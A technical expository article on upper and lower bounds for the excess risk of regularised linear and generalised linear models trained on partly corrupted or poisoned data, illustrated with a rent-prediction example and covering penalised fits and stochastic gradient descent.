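# Excess risk of regularised linear models trained on partly corrupted data

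## What is being bounded, and what may the attacker change?

A linear model predicts an outcome by multiplying each measured feature by a weight and adding up the results. If x lists the d features and w lists their weights, the prediction is w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. A generalised linear model applies a further function to this sum. Logistic regression, for example, turns it into the probability that the answer is yes. Training uses n examples to choose the weights, where each example is an input x together with its correct answer y, the label.

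Some of the training examples may be wrong. A clerk may mistype an entry, a sensor may drift, or someone with access to the database may plant false records, which is called data poisoning. Statisticians have studied faulty records since the 1960s, and computer scientists have studied malicious ones since the 1980s. Both groups ask how much worse the trained model then predicts on sound data, and they answer with upper and lower bounds on excess risk.

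Suppose a city housing office predicts monthly rents, measured in hundreds of euros above or below the city average. The simplest version has one feature x, floor area, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one. Rents follow y = 2x plus ordinary noise with standard deviation σ = 1, so the best weight w* is 2. The office starts from last year's weight, w0 = 1, so the distance D between w0 and w* is 1. A fuller version has d = 100 such features, n = 10,000 past lettings and the same σ and D.

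A loss function scores each prediction against its label. *Thinking Outside the Ball* (Amir, Livni and Srebro, 2022) writes the general case as ℓ(w·φ(x), y), where φ is any fixed map from raw inputs to features and ℓ is convex in its first argument. A convex curve never rises above the straight line between two of its points, so if no small change to the weights lowers the loss, no other weights have a lower loss. The squared loss (y − w·x)², the absolute loss |y − w·x| and, for labels of +1 and −1, the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y w·x)) are all convex.

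These losses differ in how hard a single bad example can pull on the weights. The gradient of an example's loss measures that pull. Under the absolute or logistic loss its length never exceeds the length of the input, however wrong the label, and G denotes the largest such length over all examples, clean or corrupt. Losses with a cap of this kind are called Lipschitz. The squared loss has no cap, because its gradient grows with the size of the miss. (The Huber loss is a compromise, quadratic for small misses and linear for large ones.)

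Training often adds a penalty for moving the weights w away from their starting point w0. The centred ridge penalty is (λ/2)‖w − w0‖², where ‖·‖ is ordinary length and λ sets the strength. Ordinary ridge regression has w0 = 0. With the squared loss, it is convenient to halve the average loss too, and halving both terms leaves the fitted weights unchanged. In the rent example, if the starting slope is 1, the unpenalised slope is 2.1 and the feature has mean square one in the sample, then the penalised slope is (2.1 + λ·1)/(1 + λ), which is 1.88 at λ = 0.25.

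Let F(w) be the expected loss of weights w on a fresh example from the clean distribution, which would have produced all the data if none had been corrupted. The excess risk of weights ŵ trained on possibly corrupted data is F(ŵ) − F(w*). For example, if the true slope is 2 and the noise variance σ² is 1, a slope of 2.1 has squared risk σ² + (2.1 − 2)² = 1.01. The true slope has risk 1, so the excess risk is 0.01.

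Many papers on robust regression instead report the prediction error, which is the root mean square gap between ŵ·x and w*·x on clean inputs. For the slope of 2.1 it is 0.1. Its square is the excess squared risk, so a prediction error must be squared before it is compared with an excess risk. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026) gives a fast algorithm with prediction error of order σ√(κε). Here ε is the corrupted fraction and κ, the condition number, is the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance of the inputs over all directions. With σ = κ = 1 and 1% corruption, the prediction error comes to 0.1, which corresponds to an excess risk of 0.01. Comparing the unsquared 0.1 with a clean excess risk of 0.01 would make the algorithm look ten times worse when the two risks are equal.

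The identity requires w* to be the best of all linear predictors, not just the best within a permitted region. Shamir (2014), in *The Sample Complexity of Learning Linear Predictors with the Squared Loss*, gives a counterexample for the restricted case. Let x and y always equal 1, and restrict the weight to the interval from −1/2 to 1/2, so the best permitted weight is 1/2. A weight of 0.4 has squared prediction error 0.01 relative to the best permitted weight, but its excess risk is 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11.

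### What clean data cost anyway

Even a perfectly clean sample leaves some excess risk, and any cost of corruption has to be judged against it.

Least squares minimises the average squared loss with no penalty. When the truth is linear, it misses w* only because of the noise in the labels. Write ξᵢ for the noise in label i and M for the sample average of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ. Then

ŵ − w* = M⁻¹ · (ξ₁x₁ + … + ξₙxₙ)/n.

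Each of the d directions contributes σ²/n to the expected excess risk, for a total of σ²d/n, which depends on neither the true weights nor w0. *Random design analysis of ridge regression* (Hsu, Kakade and Zhang, 2011) reviews this as an exact result for a fixed design, where the test inputs are the training inputs.

The figure changes slightly when the test inputs are fresh. Mourtada (2019) proved in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* that no method has a smaller worst-case expected excess risk than least squares when the truth is linear and w* may lie anywhere. This minimax risk is at least σ²d/(n − d + 1) for every distribution of inputs and equals σ²d/(n − d − 1) for Gaussian inputs. In the rent example with 100 features, both expressions round to 0.0101, so 0.01 is a fair baseline.

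Mourtada's result requires n ≥ d and an input distribution under which every fixed hyperplane has probability zero. Otherwise, all n inputs might lie in one hyperplane and give no information about the remaining direction, which makes the worst-case expected risk infinite. Any finite bound must then depend on the size of w*.

A centred ridge penalty reduces the noise term at the price of a pull towards w0. Subtracting w0·x from every label turns the problem into ordinary ridge regression with true weights w* − w0, whose length is D. Published results for w0 = 0 therefore carry over with D in place of ‖w*‖. For uncorrelated features of variance one, the fixed-design formula in Hsu and colleagues becomes

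expected excess risk = λ²D²/(1 + λ)² + σ²d/(n(1 + λ)²).

The first term is the bias, which grows with D and vanishes at λ = 0. The second is the variance, which grows with σ and shrinks as λ grows. The excess risk is smallest at λ = σ²d/(nD²), where it equals aD²/(a + D²), with a = σ²d/n.

In the rent example, a = 0.01 and D = 1, so the best penalty is λ = 0.01, which reduces the excess risk only from 0.0100 to 0.0099. If last year's weights had been within 0.1 of the truth, the best penalty would have halved the excess risk to 0.005. With D = 1, a penalty of λ = 1 raises the excess risk to about 0.25.

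Mourtada and Rosasco (2022), in *An elementary analysis of ridge regression with random design*, study fresh inputs of length at most R. They bound the bias by λD² and the variance by σ²d/n, up to factors that stay near one when λ is well above R²/n. Setting λ near R²/n gives a total of order (σ²d + R²D²)/n. The total depends on D, but the term containing D shrinks at the same 1/n rate as the noise term.

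But an upper bound can exaggerate the role of D, so a D² in the bound is not by itself evidence of a D² in the error. At λ = 0.01 and D = 1, the exact fixed-design bias above is about 0.0001, while λD² is 0.01, a hundred times larger. Mourtada and Rosasco point out that their bias term is loose when w* lies mostly along the directions in which the inputs vary most.

Lipschitz losses call for a different argument, one that Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, trace to Bousquet and Elisseeff. Swap one training example for another. The gradient of the training objective changes by at most 2G/n. Because the penalty gives the objective a curvature of at least λ, its minimiser moves by at most 2G/(λn), and a move of that length changes the loss on any example by at most 2G²/(λn). On average, then, the clean risk exceeds the training loss by no more than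 that amount. The penalty adds a cost of its own, at most λD²/2, since that is its value at w*. Together,

expected excess risk ≤ λD²/2 + 2G²/(λn),

and λ = 2G/(D√n) brings the right-hand side down to 2GD/√n.

Up to constants, this is the clean rate GD/√n. *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (2019) gives the case G = D = 1, where a method that processes one example at a time and keeps the weights inside a ball of radius one reaches an expected excess risk of 1/√n, or 0.01 with 10,000 examples.

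The match with the least-squares figure is a coincidence of the chosen values. The least-squares figure, σ²d/n, is in squared units, unlike GD/√n, and it shrinks faster as n grows. With a million examples, σ²d/n falls to 0.0001 and GD/√n only to 0.001.

G = D = 1 also describes an easier problem than the 100-feature rent model. An input with 100 features of variance one has a typical length of 10, so the absolute loss has G of about 10 and the rate is 0.1. Rescaling the inputs does not help, because dividing them by ten multiplies the weights, and therefore D, by ten.

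GD/√n contains D because it allows for losses without curvature. Suppose a single weight w must stay within D of w0, and the loss is −Gz(w − w0), where z is either +1 or −1. If z averages 1/√n, the best weight is w0 + D; if it averages −1/√n, the best weight is w0 − D. A sample of n draws points to the wrong sign about one time in six, and choosing the wrong end gives an excess risk of 2GD/√n. Because this loss is linear, the data can indicate which way to move w but not how far, so the excess risk of a wrong choice grows with the size of the permitted region. σ²d/n does not contain D because the squared loss curves upwards on both sides of its minimum, which lets the data locate w* wherever it lies once the inputs cover every direction.

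The squared loss avoids a dependence on D only under these conditions. Shamir does not assume a linear truth, only that inputs have length at most 1, labels have size at most Y and weights have length at most B, with B at least 2Y. No method can then guarantee an expected excess risk below a constant times the smallest of Y², (B² + dY²)/n and BY/√n. The bound on the weights matters even with a single feature. In Shamir's hard case, the feature equals 1 with probability of order 1/n and is otherwise small or zero, so the sample may well miss the inputs that determine the best weight.

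Having too many features has a similar effect. When the truth is linear but d is so large that σ²d/n gives no useful guarantee, Hsu and colleagues obtain a rate of σrB/√n for inputs of length at most r and true weights of length at most B. After the shift by w0, this rate becomes σrD/√n. In the rent example, r is near 10, so this rate would be 0.1, and the dimension-based figure of 0.01 is the better guide.

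The choice of training method matters less for linear models than for convex problems in general. Burla and Livni construct a convex Lipschitz problem with six times as many dimensions as examples. With probability at least one half, every exact minimiser of the average loss on this problem has excess risk above a fixed constant, while penalised training still achieves excess risk of order 1/√n. Generalised linear models with a single output do not have this problem. Amir and colleagues show that the expected gap between clean risk and training loss is at most 2GD/√n simultaneously for all weights within D of any fixed centre, which may be w0. That argument fails for linear models with several outputs, but *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) shows that they can still be learned within a fixed distance of a starting matrix when the loss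 is convex and Lipschitz.

Achieving the GD/√n bound requires a penalty or step size that matches D, which nobody knows in advance. When gradient descent uses a step size chosen without knowing D, the guarantee in Amir and colleagues grows as D² + 1 instead of D, up to logarithmic factors.

### Five ways for the data to go wrong

All these rates assume that every record is genuine. The table lists five departures from that assumption, in rough order of strength.

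| Model | What the adversary sees | What may change | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | There is no adversary | Labels | A fixed probability of error |
| Huber contamination | The clean distribution, but not the sample | Whole records, by mixing in false ones | Each record is false with probability ε |
| Label corruption | The whole sample, in the strongest version | Labels | εn labels |
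| Small perturbations | The whole sample | Every input, slightly | A cap on each shift and on their sum |
| Strong contamination | The whole sample | Any records, inputs and labels alike | εn records |

**Random label noise.** In classification, each label flips with probability β. *Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang, Mianjy and Arora, 2021) counts this as a form of poisoning, although the flips are random. In regression, random errors with mean zero only raise σ. Suppose 1% of the rents have an extra error of plus or minus 10 (1,000 euros), with equal probability. The noise variance rises from 1 to 2, and the least-squares baseline rises from 0.01 to 0.02. This increase in the baseline shrinks towards zero at the usual rate as more data are added.

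**Huber contamination.** Peter Huber proposed this model in 1964. The data come from a mixture (1 − ε)P + εH, where P is the clean distribution and H can be any distribution. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) notes that the adversary can add false records but cannot remove genuine probability. The number of false records can vary, and *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) stresses that only its average equals εn. With ε = 1% and 10,000 lettings, the count is 100 on average and usually falls between 80 and 120.

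A slightly stronger variant lets the adversary replace P with any distribution within ε of it in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The adversary can then remove genuine records as well as add false ones.

Under **label corruption**, the floor areas stay correct and only the rents are false. The harm depends on what the falsifier can take into account. In the rent example with one Gaussian feature, the falsifier again changes 1% of the rents by 10, but now raises them for flats larger than average and lowers them for smaller ones. If the falsifier picks the 100 flats at random, the least-squares slope shifts by about 0.08, which adds 0.0064 to the excess risk at every sample size. If the falsifier picks the 100 flats with the most extreme floor areas, the slope shifts by about 0.29, which adds 0.084,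 thirteen times as much.

*Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) draws the corresponding distinctions. In its weakest versions, the adversary contaminates labels without regard to the inputs. In a stronger version, the false label can depend on the input. In the strongest, the corrupted share can also vary from input to input, as when the falsifier targets the extreme flats. This last version is neither weaker nor stronger than Huber's model, so the table's order is a convenience rather than a strict ranking. Its adversary can replace nearly all the honest labels in one region, which Huber's cannot, but can never change an input.

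**Small perturbations.** Some attacks shift many inputs a little and leave the labels unchanged. Wang and colleagues describe the shifts δ₁, …, δₙ by two budgets, the largest single length ‖δᵢ‖ and the sum of all the lengths. Moving all 10,000 floor areas by 0.01 uses a total of 100, and so does moving one by 100. Their adversary has the clean sample and unlimited computing power but does not know the random choices the training algorithm will make.

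The fraction of records corrupted does not describe an attack well when every record may be slightly off. Huber-type models cap the probability that a record has changed, whereas Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, cap the average size of the change. Their motivating example is hospitals whose imaging equipment differs systematically, so that every scan shifts slightly and none is an outlier. *Robust W-GAN-Based Estimation Under Wasserstein Contamination* (2021) studies regression under the same kind of limit. The two limits can require different methods. A few gross outliers are enough to ruin ordinary least squares, but Chao and Dobriban prove that it is exactly minimax for prediction under a cap of any size on the mean square shift.

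**Strong contamination.** *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) defines an adversary who inspects the n clean samples and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. Adil and colleagues extend the definition to regression, where the adversary replaces both the input and the label. The housing office would receive 10,000 records, of which about 100 are fabrications chosen with full knowledge of the rest. A fabricated record may be a leverage point, meaning that its input is so extreme that it affects the fit far more than an ordinary record does.

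Computer scientists arrived at this adversary separately. Leslie Valiant asked in 1985 how many errors in the examples a learning algorithm could provably tolerate, and Michael Kearns and Ming Li studied the question for worst-case errors in 1993. In their malicious noise model, an adversary rewrites randomly selected examples. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) shows that malicious noise is at least as hard for a learner as Huber contamination. In the later "nasty" model, which is equivalent to strong contamination, the adversary also chooses which examples to rewrite.

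*The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) names two advantages an adversary can have over Huber's, seeing the sample and removing points. Seeing the sample helps the adversary less than it seems to. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* proves that a learner that can cope with total-variation contamination, where the adversary never sees the sample, can also cope with nasty noise if it collects more data and trains on a random part of them. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) extends the equivalence to attacks on labels alone.

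An attacker who can remove points can sometimes erase all information about the mean. Diakonikolas and Kane describe distributions in which only a fraction ε of the sample carries that information, and the attacker can delete that fraction. Results under strong contamination therefore always assume something about the clean inputs, and Adil and colleagues note that bounding the covariance of those inputs is not enough.

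Adversarial corruption also differs from random noise in that more data does not reduce the error to zero, which Diakonikolas and Kane show is true even in Huber's model. In the simplest regression, the only feature is a constant and the single weight is the average rent. Two Gaussian distributions with variance one and means 0.025 apart overlap so much that, with ε = 1%, an adversary can add a different H to each and make the two mixtures identical. No amount of data can then tell them apart, so any estimate is off by at least 0.0125 in one of the two cases, a squared error of about 0.00016. This is much smaller than the clean excess risk of 0.01 with 100 features and 10,000 lettings, but larger than the clean excess risk of 0.0001 with a million lettings.

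## Why can the added risk grow with the distance from the starting point?

Ordinary penalised training uses every record it receives. With the squared loss, one false label is then enough to move the fit as far as an attacker likes. Take the rent example with floor area as the only feature. If its mean square in the sample is one, the ridge slope is

(average of xᵢyᵢ + λw0)/(1 + λ).

Raising the label of record i by Δ therefore moves the slope by xᵢΔ/(n(1 + λ)). With 10,000 lettings, λ = 0.25 and a flat one standard deviation larger than average, the slope moves by Δ/12,500. A false rent of 125,000, in hundreds of euros, moves it by 10 and produces an excess risk near 100. With a stronger penalty, the attacker has to enter a larger number to do the same damage, but no fixed λ limits the damage. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) similarly warns that if a defender trains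 a classifier on all the data, a single planted point can in some cases change the model arbitrarily.

A loss with bounded gradients removes this weakness. In *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization*, Christmann and Steinwart (2007) generated 101 points along a straight line, with inputs from −5 to 5 and noise of standard deviation 1, and then moved one point to input −2 and label 100. This outlier shifted the least-squares curve much more than it shifted a fit whose loss grows only linearly. But adding as many as three points with input 100 and label 0 changed a straight-line fit a great deal, even with the linear-growth loss. These were leverage points, whose gradients under such a loss are still as long as their inputs.

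So any bound needs a limit on what one example can contribute, and that limit has to cover inputs as well as labels. It can come from the permitted range of the data. *Generating Poisoning Attacks Against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues, 2025) confines the planted feature values to the interval from 0 to 1 and holds the planted labels fixed. These restrictions limit how far the attack can move the ridge weights. The results below assume that the gradient bound G holds for every example, clean or corrupted.

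### The bound for a penalised fit

Let C(w) be the average loss over the n clean examples, and L(w) the average loss over the examples the model trains on. The penalised fit ŵ minimises L(w) + (λ/2)‖w − w0‖². We want to know how much worse ŵ can be than w* on the clean sample, which is the difference C(ŵ) − C(w*).

The adversary changes at most εn examples. Each change alters one gradient by at most 2G, because the old and new gradients both have length at most G. The gradients of C and L therefore differ by at most 2εG at every w, so the gap between C and L changes by at most 2εG per unit of distance.

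Since ŵ minimises the penalised training loss, it does at least as well on it as w* does. Writing r for the distance from w0 to ŵ,

L(ŵ) − L(w*) ≤ λD²/2 − λr²/2.

Replacing L by C adds at most 2εG times the distance between ŵ and w*, and that distance is at most r + D. Therefore

C(ŵ) − C(w*) ≤ 2εGD + λD²/2 + (2εGr − λr²/2).

The bracket is largest at r = 2εG/λ, where it equals 2ε²G²/λ. This gives

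C(ŵ) − C(w*) ≤ 2εGD + λD²/2 + 2ε²G²/λ.

The term λD²/2 accounts for the risk added by penalising the right answer. The term 2ε²G²/λ accounts for the risk added when the adversary moves the fit away from w0, and it shrinks as the penalty grows. Their sum is smallest at λ = 2εG/D, where each term equals εGD and the whole bound is 4εGD. At this λ, the penalty's gradient at distance D from w0 has size λD = 2εG, which is the largest change the adversary can make to the average gradient.

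This derivation does not use convexity. If the loss is convex, the penalised training loss curves upwards by at least λ in every direction, so its value at w* exceeds its minimum by at least (λ/2)‖ŵ − w*‖². Including that term removes 2εGD from the bound and leaves λD²/2 + 2ε²G²/λ, which equals 2εGD at the same λ.

These bounds concern the clean sample, and the excess risk concerns fresh examples. An adversary who sees the whole sample can steer the fit towards weights on which that sample happens to be misleading, so the sampling error has to be under control for all reachable weights at once. For generalised linear models with one output, the result of Amir and colleagues described earlier does this within any fixed distance of w0. The calculation is simplest if training forbids weights further than D from w0 and drops the penalty. Then ŵ and w* are at most 2D apart, the corruption costs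 at most 4εGD on the clean sample, and

expected excess risk ≤ 4εGD + 2GD/√n.

If a penalty replaces the hard limit, the fit could end up further than D from the starting point, and sampling error could add to that distance. A penalty weight λ of order (G/D)(ε + 1/√n) keeps the distance within a fixed multiple of D, and the total excess risk is again of order εGD + GD/√n. When ε is zero, this λ has the same order as the choice for clean data.

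The result assumes that the clean examples are independent, the cap G also applies to the adversary's examples, the minimisation is exact, and λ is chosen with knowledge of ε, G and D. It holds under strong contamination and does not require the true relationship to be linear or the noise to follow any particular distribution.

Published versions of the argument mostly come from online learning, where a method processes examples one at a time. Zhang and Cutkosky (2025) show in *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization* that if the weights stay in a region of width W and each of k corrupted gradients is off by at most G, the corruption adds at most kGW to the total loss of a method that ignores it. This is at most εGW per example, where ε = k/n. Wang and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for stochastic gradient descent.

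The closest result for excess risk is in van Erven, Sachs and colleagues (2021), *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers*. Under Huber contamination with ε at most one half, their method has excess risk at most 12εGW plus a sampling term of order GW/√n, with high probability. The constant is larger partly because W is the full width of the region, or 2D when w0 is in the middle, and partly because the method allows corrupted gradients of any length and so needs a filter. The filter keeps a list of the k + 1 longest gradients so far, where k is the largest number of outliers expected, and discards any gradient more than twice as long as the shortest on the list. Once the list is full, at least one gradient on it must be genuine, so the filter discards everything longer than 2G.

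### Why a simpler argument gives √ε

A more familiar approach asks how far corruption can move the fit. Let v be the penalised fit to the clean sample and m its distance from ŵ. The earlier argument for swapping one example applies equally to εn of them and gives

m ≤ 2εG/λ.

Christmann and Steinwart proved a stability bound of this type for kernel regression with convex Lipschitz losses. When their penalty is written in the notation used here, their constant is twice the one in this bound.

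A move of length m changes the clean loss by at most Gm, and the clean loss of the clean fit v exceeds that of w* by at most λD²/2. The excess risk is therefore at most λD²/2 + 2εG²/λ. This bound is smallest at λ = 2G√ε/D, where it equals 2GD√ε. For ε = 1% and G = D = 1, that is 0.2, five times the 0.04 from the direct argument.

The bound is loose because it multiplies the whole distance by G, which assumes that the clean loss rises at its steepest possible rate all the way. The clean loss cannot be that steep at ŵ. The gradient of L there cancels the gradient of the penalty, so it has size λr. The gradient of C differs from the gradient of L by at most 2εG, so the slope of C at ŵ is at most 2εG + λr.

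An added risk of order √ε is unavoidable under a weaker assumption. In *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Gao, Lowy and colleagues (2024) assume only that the mean square of the gradients in each direction is at most G², so a few genuine examples may have very long gradients. They prove that the best guarantee under strong contamination is then of order GD√ε + GD√(d/n), up to logarithmic factors.

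An example shows where the √ε comes from. Suppose that just under 1% of the genuine examples pull the weight in one direction with force 10G and the rest do not pull. The mean square is just under G², and the average pull is about 0.1G. An adversary can replace all the informative examples with uninformative ones, so the data no longer show whether the weight should go up or down. If the weight can move up to D from its starting point in either direction, any answer has an excess risk of about 0.1GD in one of the two cases. When every gradient is at most G, deleting 1% of the examples can hide an average pull of at most 0.01G.

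### Why no method can avoid the dependence on D

The same idea gives a lower bound when every gradient is bounded. Suppose the only feature always equals 1, each label is +1 or −1, w0 = 0, and the loss is the absolute loss. For w between −1 and 1, the loss is 1 − w when the label is +1 and 1 + w when it is −1.

Suppose there are two possible clean distributions, one where the label is +1 with probability 1/2 + δ and one where it is −1 with that probability. For w in [−1, 1], the clean risks are 1 − 2δw and 1 + 2δw, so the best weights are 1 and −1, and D = 1 in both cases. The excess risks are 2δ(1 − w) and 2δ(1 + w). These add up to 4δ, so every w in this interval has excess risk of at least 2δ in one of the two cases. Weights outside the interval are worse still.

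Now set δ = ε/(2(1 − ε)). Under Huber contamination, the adversary adds labels of −1 in the first case and +1 in the second. The share of positive labels in the first case becomes

(1 − ε)(1/2 + δ) = 1/2,

and by symmetry it is also 1/2 in the second. In both cases the training labels look like flips of a fair coin, and no quantity of them reveals which case holds. Any method therefore has expected excess risk of at least 2δ = ε/(1 − ε) in one case. Changing the feature to G and the labels to ±GD turns this floor into εGD/(1 − ε).

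The adversary has hidden a slope of about εG in the clean loss from the learner. The added risk from missing that slope is proportional to D, the distance the weight should have moved.

Under strong contamination, an adversary can replace genuine records and so hide a gap between the label frequencies that is twice as large. If 51% of the clean labels are +1, changing 1% of all labels from +1 to −1 leaves an even split. The training loss is then flat between −1 and 1, so any penalty, however weak, keeps the fit at w0 = 0. The excess risk of this fit is 2ε, or 0.02. In large samples this equals the sharper upper bound of 2εGD, so for convex losses that bound cannot be improved even by a constant factor.

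Van Erven and colleagues use a similar pair of distributions with linear losses to show that the error does not vanish with more data. They state a lower bound of about twice εGD/(1 − ε), but in their example a weight at the midpoint of the interval has an error of only εGD/(1 − ε). Wang and colleagues also give a matching lower bound on the interval from −1 to 1, for methods that receive corrupted gradients.

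These examples all rely on clean losses that are linear between the candidate answers. Suppose the clean loss instead has curvature of at least μ in every direction over the relevant region. At an unpenalised fit, the slope of the clean loss is at most 2εG, and with this curvature a slope that small occurs only near the minimum. The excess risk on the clean sample is then at most (2εG)²/(2μ) = 2ε²G²/μ, which does not depend on D. For ε = 1% and G = μ = 1, this bound is 0.0002. Whether the clean loss has this curvature depends on the inputs and the label noise.

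### One per cent corruption in numbers

The table sets ε = 1%, G = 1 and n = 10,000.

| Quantity | Formula | D = 1 | D = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best penalty in the direct argument | λ = 2εG/D | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Upper bound on the cost of corruption | 4εGD | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Sharper bound for convex losses | 2εGD | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Upper bound from the stability argument | 2GD√ε | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Floor under Huber contamination | εGD/(1 − ε) | 0.0101 | 0.0505 |
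| Clean rate | GD/√n | 0.01 | 0.05 |

If the starting point is five times further from the best model, every term in the added risk is five times larger. The penalty also needs to be five times weaker, because a strong pull towards a poor starting point itself adds risk.

In the 100-feature rent model with the absolute loss, where G is about 10 and D = 1, the bound 4εGD is about 0.4, or 40 euros of additional average error per letting.

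Corruption adds more error than sampling when εGD exceeds GD/√n, that is, when ε exceeds 1/√n. G and D cancel, so a better starting point lowers the total error without changing this threshold. The threshold is 1% with 10,000 examples, or 100 false records, and 0.1% with a million examples, or 1,000 false records. The tolerable number of false records therefore grows only as the square root of the sample size. Van Erven and colleagues likewise find that about √n outliers do not worsen the rate achieved on clean data. The exact threshold depends on the constants. In the upper bound 4εGD + 2GD/√n, for example, the two terms are equal at ε = 1/(2√n), half the threshold above.

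### When D or ε is unknown

The best λ depends on the ratio ε/D, and a practitioner seldom knows either number. Suppose the chosen penalty is c times the best one. The bound on the clean sample becomes

εGD(2 + c + 1/c),

which is 4εGD at c = 1. An error by a factor of five in either direction multiplies the bound by 1.8, and an error by a factor of 100 multiplies it by about 25. A rough guess is therefore good enough, but a wild one is not. If an office assumes D = 1 when the truth is 5, with ε = 1% and G = 1, its bound is 0.36 instead of 0.20.

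Both kinds of error can increase the excess risk, even when the bound overstates the increase. As an example of a penalty that is too strong, suppose 5% of the examples have feature 1 and label 5, and the rest have feature 0 and label 0. The best weight is 5. With w0 = 0 and λ = 0.02, the absolute-loss fit gives a weight of only 2.5, and its excess risk is 0.125 even without corruption.

A penalty that is too weak can lead to a large excess risk even if the starting point is perfect. Suppose half a per cent of the clean examples have feature 1 and label 0, and the rest have feature 0, so that w* = w0 = 0. The adversary replaces 1% of the records, all taken from those with feature 0, with records that have feature 1 and label 1,000. The false records pull the weight up with force 0.01 and the genuine records with feature 1 pull it back with force 0.005, so the weight rises until the penalty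 supplies the remaining 0.005. At λ = 0.02, the weight reaches 0.25 and the excess risk is 0.00125. At λ = 0.0001, the weight reaches 50 and the excess risk is 0.25.

The weak penalty in this example matches the usual rule for clean data, λ = 2G/(D√n), which gives 0.0001 for 400 million examples and an assumed D of 1. If the corrupted fraction ε stays fixed as n grows, λ keeps shrinking under this rule and the term 2ε²G²/λ keeps growing. A λ based on both ε and n stops shrinking once ε exceeds 1/√n.

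Some online methods adapt to D. The method in *Gradient-Variation Regret Bounds for Unconstrained Online Learning* (Zhao, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) works without knowing D or G in advance when the data is clean and the losses are smooth and convex. But methods that adapt to D can be fragile under corruption, because they reach distant answers by letting the weights grow exponentially fast. Zhang and Cutkosky show this with a standard method and the loss |w − 1|, repeated for 400 rounds. When they reversed the gradient in 20 consecutive rounds, starting at round 300, the weight moved rapidly away from 1.

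The method shortens any gradient longer than G and adds a penalty that grows with the largest weight so far. Its excess risk is of order GD(ε + 1/√n), up to logarithmic factors, and it does not need to know D. The paper also proves a matching lower bound for every D. If the starting point is already the best model, the total loss exceeds that of staying there by at most a small constant fixed in advance, however many gradients the adversary corrupts. The method needs to know G and a ceiling on the number of corrupted examples. When G is unknown, the bound gains a term of order ε(D² + G²), and the paper leaves open whether the dependence on the amount of corruption is the best possible.

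The ceiling on corruption is harder to remove, because the filter of van Erven and colleagues also needs one. *LEARN* (2024) covers an unknown number of outliers, but it assumes strongly convex losses, which have a guaranteed minimum curvature. The absolute and logistic losses are not strongly convex.

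## Does training that stays near the starting point protect the model?

Much training uses no penalty. An algorithm starts at w0, takes many small steps towards a lower training loss, and stops. If the weights stay close to w0, false records can do little harm, so ordinary training may protect a model even when nobody designed it to. The amount of protection depends on what keeps the weights close and on the kind of corruption.

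### Poisoned data as poisoned gradients

Stochastic gradient descent takes one example at a time, computes the gradient of its loss, and subtracts η times that gradient from the weights. The examples influence the weights only through these gradients, so Wang and colleagues describe an attack by its effect on the gradients. If ĝₜ is the gradient that the clean example would have produced at step t, the algorithm receives ĝₜ + ζₜ, where ζₜ is the change the attack causes.

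For a linear classifier with loss ℓ(y w·x), the gradient is the slope of ℓ multiplied by yx. Shifting the input by δ changes x itself and also changes the slope. Suppose the slope never exceeds L and changes at a rate of at most α, the inputs have length at most R, and the weights have length at most D. Then

‖ζ‖ ≤ (L + αDR)‖δ‖.

The logistic loss has L = 1 and α = 1/4, so with D = R = 1 an input shift of 0.01 changes the gradient by at most 0.0125. Flipping a label changes the logistic gradient by exactly the length of the input, whatever the current weights are.

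The guarantee in Wang and colleagues covers any convex expected loss F. Every permitted w has length at most D. The clean gradients are correct on average and have mean square at most G², and no single ζₜ is longer than B. The algorithm takes T steps with η = D/((G + B)√T), and after any step that leaves the permitted set it returns to the nearest permitted point. The average of the weights over all T steps then satisfies

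expected excess risk ≤ 5D(G + B)/(2√T) + 2D(‖ζ₁‖ + … + ‖ζ_T‖)/T.

With a single pass through the data, T equals n.

The proof tracks the squared distance from the current weights wₜ to w*. A step against the corrupted gradient g changes this squared distance by −2ηg·(wₜ − w*) + η²‖g‖², and returning to the permitted set never increases it. The squared distance starts at no more than 4D² and cannot fall below zero, so summing over the T steps limits the average of g·(wₜ − w*) to 2D²/(ηT) + η(G + B)²/2, which equals 5D(G + B)/(2√T) for the chosen η. Replacing g with the clean gradient changes the product at step t by at most 2D‖ζₜ‖, because wₜ and w* are at most 2D apart. By convexity, the bound on the clean products also gives a bound on the excess risk.

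Wang and colleagues give a matching lower bound for G = B = 1, where any algorithm that requests T gradients has excess risk of at least order 1/√T + (‖ζ₁‖ + … + ‖ζ_T‖)/T on some problem. The corruption term arises much as in the earlier coin-flip example. An attacker can hide which way the weight should move by cancelling a slope of b at every step, which requires ‖ζₜ‖ = b.

If the attack changes a fraction ε of the gradients by the full length B, the bound never falls below 2DεB, however large the sample. When all gradients have length at most G, B is at most 2G and this floor is 4εGD, the same as in the direct argument for a penalised fit. With ε = 1% and G = D = 1, the floor is 0.04, while the sampling term falls from 0.075 with 10,000 examples to 0.0075 with a million.

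A total perturbation of order √T does not slow the rate, because the sampling and corruption terms then both shrink as 1/√T. For example, moving each of 10,000 inputs by 0.01 adds at most 0.025 under the logistic loss with D = R = 1. Moving one input by 100 adds the same amount through the corruption term, but B could then be as large as 125 instead of 0.0125, which would raise the sampling term from about 0.025 to 3.15. A filter for large gradients, like the one in van Erven and colleagues, would exclude that record.

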